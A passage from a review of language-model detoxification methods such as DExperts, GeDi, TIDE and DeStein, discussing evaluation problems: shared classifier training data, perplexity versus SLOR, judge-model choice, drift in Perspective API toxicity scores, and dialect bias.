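The sentiment test in the DExperts paper has a mild form of this problem. Liu and colleagues report that the guides and the classifier used to score the output were trained on the same collection of film reviews, so both could have learned the same quirks. The effect was probably small, because retraining GeDi on those reviews lowered its score by one or two points. Lorandi and Belz used three classifiers, which offers some protection, though two were trained on a version of the same collection.

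TIDE adjusts each prompt's embeddings until the toxicity score falls below 0.5. The usual test applies the same score and threshold, which gives TIDE an advantage. Saglam and Kalogerias re-ran older methods on GPT-2 Large with the same difficult prompts. DeStein and Toxification Reversal edit hidden activations.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Average score of the most toxic continuation | Perplexity |
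|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.9% | 0.591 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 0.527 | 4.2 |
| Toxification Reversal | 32.1% | 0.334 | 6.6 |
| GeDi | 25.0% | 0.297 | 7.5 |
| DeStein | 6.2% | 0.116 | 8.7 |
| RAD, strongest setting | 4.6% | 0.134 | 7.2 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 0.156 | 5.5 |

TIDE has by far the lowest share of toxic prompts, but DeStein and RAD have lower average toxicity scores. TIDE moves texts just far enough to fall below the threshold used in this test. Its lower perplexity is a more convincing advantage.

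DExperts did worse than GeDi in this comparison, although it did better than GeDi in the DExperts paper. Its perplexity was close to the base model's, so its guiding models apparently had little influence. A likely reason is the temperature of 0.1, which makes the most probable token so dominant that moderate adjustments rarely change which token is chosen. Saglam and Kalogerias give this explanation for the failure of another method, SASA.

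### How perplexity misranks text

Perplexity penalizes rare words even where they fit. Lorandi and Belz therefore also used SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, which compares each token's probability in context with its overall frequency:

SLOR(x) = (1/n) [ln p(x) − Σ_t ln f(x_t)]

Here n is the number of tokens and f(x_t) is the probability of token x_t without any context. A higher SLOR is better. Suppose two five-word sentences differ only in their last word, and a scoring model gives each of the four shared words a probability of 1/20. If the last word is a common one with a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 24, and if it is a rare one with a probability of 1/5,000, the perplexity is 60. But SLOR is the same for both sentences if the common word accounts for one word in 1,000 of ordinary text and the rare one for one in 100,000, because each is then 20 times as likely here as in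 ordinary text.

Perplexity and SLOR agreed closely on the specialized systems in the sentiment test, with a correlation of −0.98, but disagreed on the chat models. With a plain instruction, Falcon's average perplexity was 1,911, over a hundred times BOLT's, but its SLOR was 12.7, close to BOLT's 13.2. Lorandi and Belz attribute this to good but uncommon wording that the scoring models did not recognize.

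A few extreme texts could have the same effect. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has a perplexity of 100,000, the average is 1,020. Averaging the logarithms, as SLOR in effect does, gives a typical perplexity of only 22. Liu and colleagues found that occasional degenerate outputs raised PPLM's average perplexity in their sentiment test to 142 for positive text and 182 for negative. In Lorandi and Belz's test, PPLM had the second-best perplexity, at 30. Reporting the median as well would help separate unusual wording from occasional breakdowns.

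SLOR does not solve the problem of repetition. CTRL had the best SLOR in the topic test even though its texts were by far the most repetitive.

The choice of scoring model matters too. Saglam and Kalogerias scored ordinary output from four models, first with a larger model from the same family and then with Qwen3 14B.

| Model that wrote the text | Scored by its own family | Scored by Qwen3 14B |
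|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.36 | 5.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.54 | 4.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.13 | 5.07 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.28 | 4.09 |

With Qwen as the judge, only the Qwen model's perplexity fell, which moved that model from last place to first. For this reason, Saglam and Kalogerias prefer to score each model with a judge from its own family. This works for comparing steered and unsteered text from one model, but it can't rank different models, because each model's score comes from a different judge with a different tokenizer.

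### Toxicity scores that change over time

Most of the toxicity figures for these methods come from Perspective, a free online service by Google's Jigsaw unit. It scores a text from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count 0.5 or more as toxic. Jigsaw retrains the model from time to time, often without announcing it.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. RealToxicityPrompts, the collection used in most detoxification tests, contained 21,744 toxic prompts when it was published in 2020. In February 2023, the service rated only 11,676 of the same prompts as toxic, a fall of 46 per cent. The collection's creators had chosen 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, but by 2023 only 5,228 sentences scored in the most toxic quarter.

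The changes also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had been running for about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of its 37 models. The share of toxic texts changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd with the same outputs.

Comparisons between detoxification methods have the same weakness. UDDIA, a method from late 2022, had an average worst-case toxicity of 33.2 per cent in its paper and 23.6 per cent when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months later. The UDDIA paper took its baseline results from the DExperts paper. After rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to those baselines. A new method can therefore appear to beat an old one just because a more lenient version of the service scored its output.

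Rescoring only the continuations isn't enough if researchers still sort the prompts by their old scores. Many prompts in the "toxic" group would no longer qualify, and these milder prompts lead to milder continuations. This makes models look safer than they are on prompts that are toxic by the current standard. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated texts with the date of scoring, and treating any result published without them as out of date.

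Even this remedy will be unavailable after 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. A downloadable classifier, such as Detoxify, gives the same text the same score every time, which makes results reproducible but also preserves any errors the classifier has.

### What detoxification can remove besides toxicity

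Some of those errors are systematic. Toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities and, according to studies that Liu and colleagues cite, in text written by racial minorities. This bias can enter a detoxified model through its training data and then go undetected because the classifier used to evaluate the model has the same bias.

Suppose that human labellers too often mark comments in a dialect as toxic. From these labels, the DExperts guides learn to treat an ordinary word in that dialect as four times as likely in toxic text as in non-toxic text. At α = 2, the strength used in the toxicity test, DExperts divides the word's odds relative to a neutral alternative by 16. The model then avoids the word even in friendly messages, and a classifier with the same bias rates its output as less toxic.

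Filtering training data can have a similar result. One baseline in the DExperts paper was GPT-2 trained further on the 2 per cent of web documents that Perspective rated least toxic. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of a dialect, few documents in that dialect will pass the filter, and the model will learn mainly from other varieties of English.

In 2021, papers by Albert Xu and others and by Johannes Welbl and others reported that detoxification can reduce a model's coverage of minority dialects. Average perplexity over ordinary web text can easily hide this loss, because these dialects make up only a small part of that text. Measuring perplexity separately on text in each dialect, before and after detoxification, would reveal it.

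Braun et al. and Siu et al. have since tested steering vectors and found other kinds of side effects, such as changes in sentiment or political judgements. Their tests cover a wider range of behaviour than the earlier work on detoxification, but they focus more on what a model says than on which groups' language it can use.

Liu and colleagues suggest adapting detoxification to individual users, partly because a word that is a slur from one speaker may be a reclaimed term from another. They also warn that someone could deliberately misuse the method by setting α to a negative value, so that the two guides make text more toxic.
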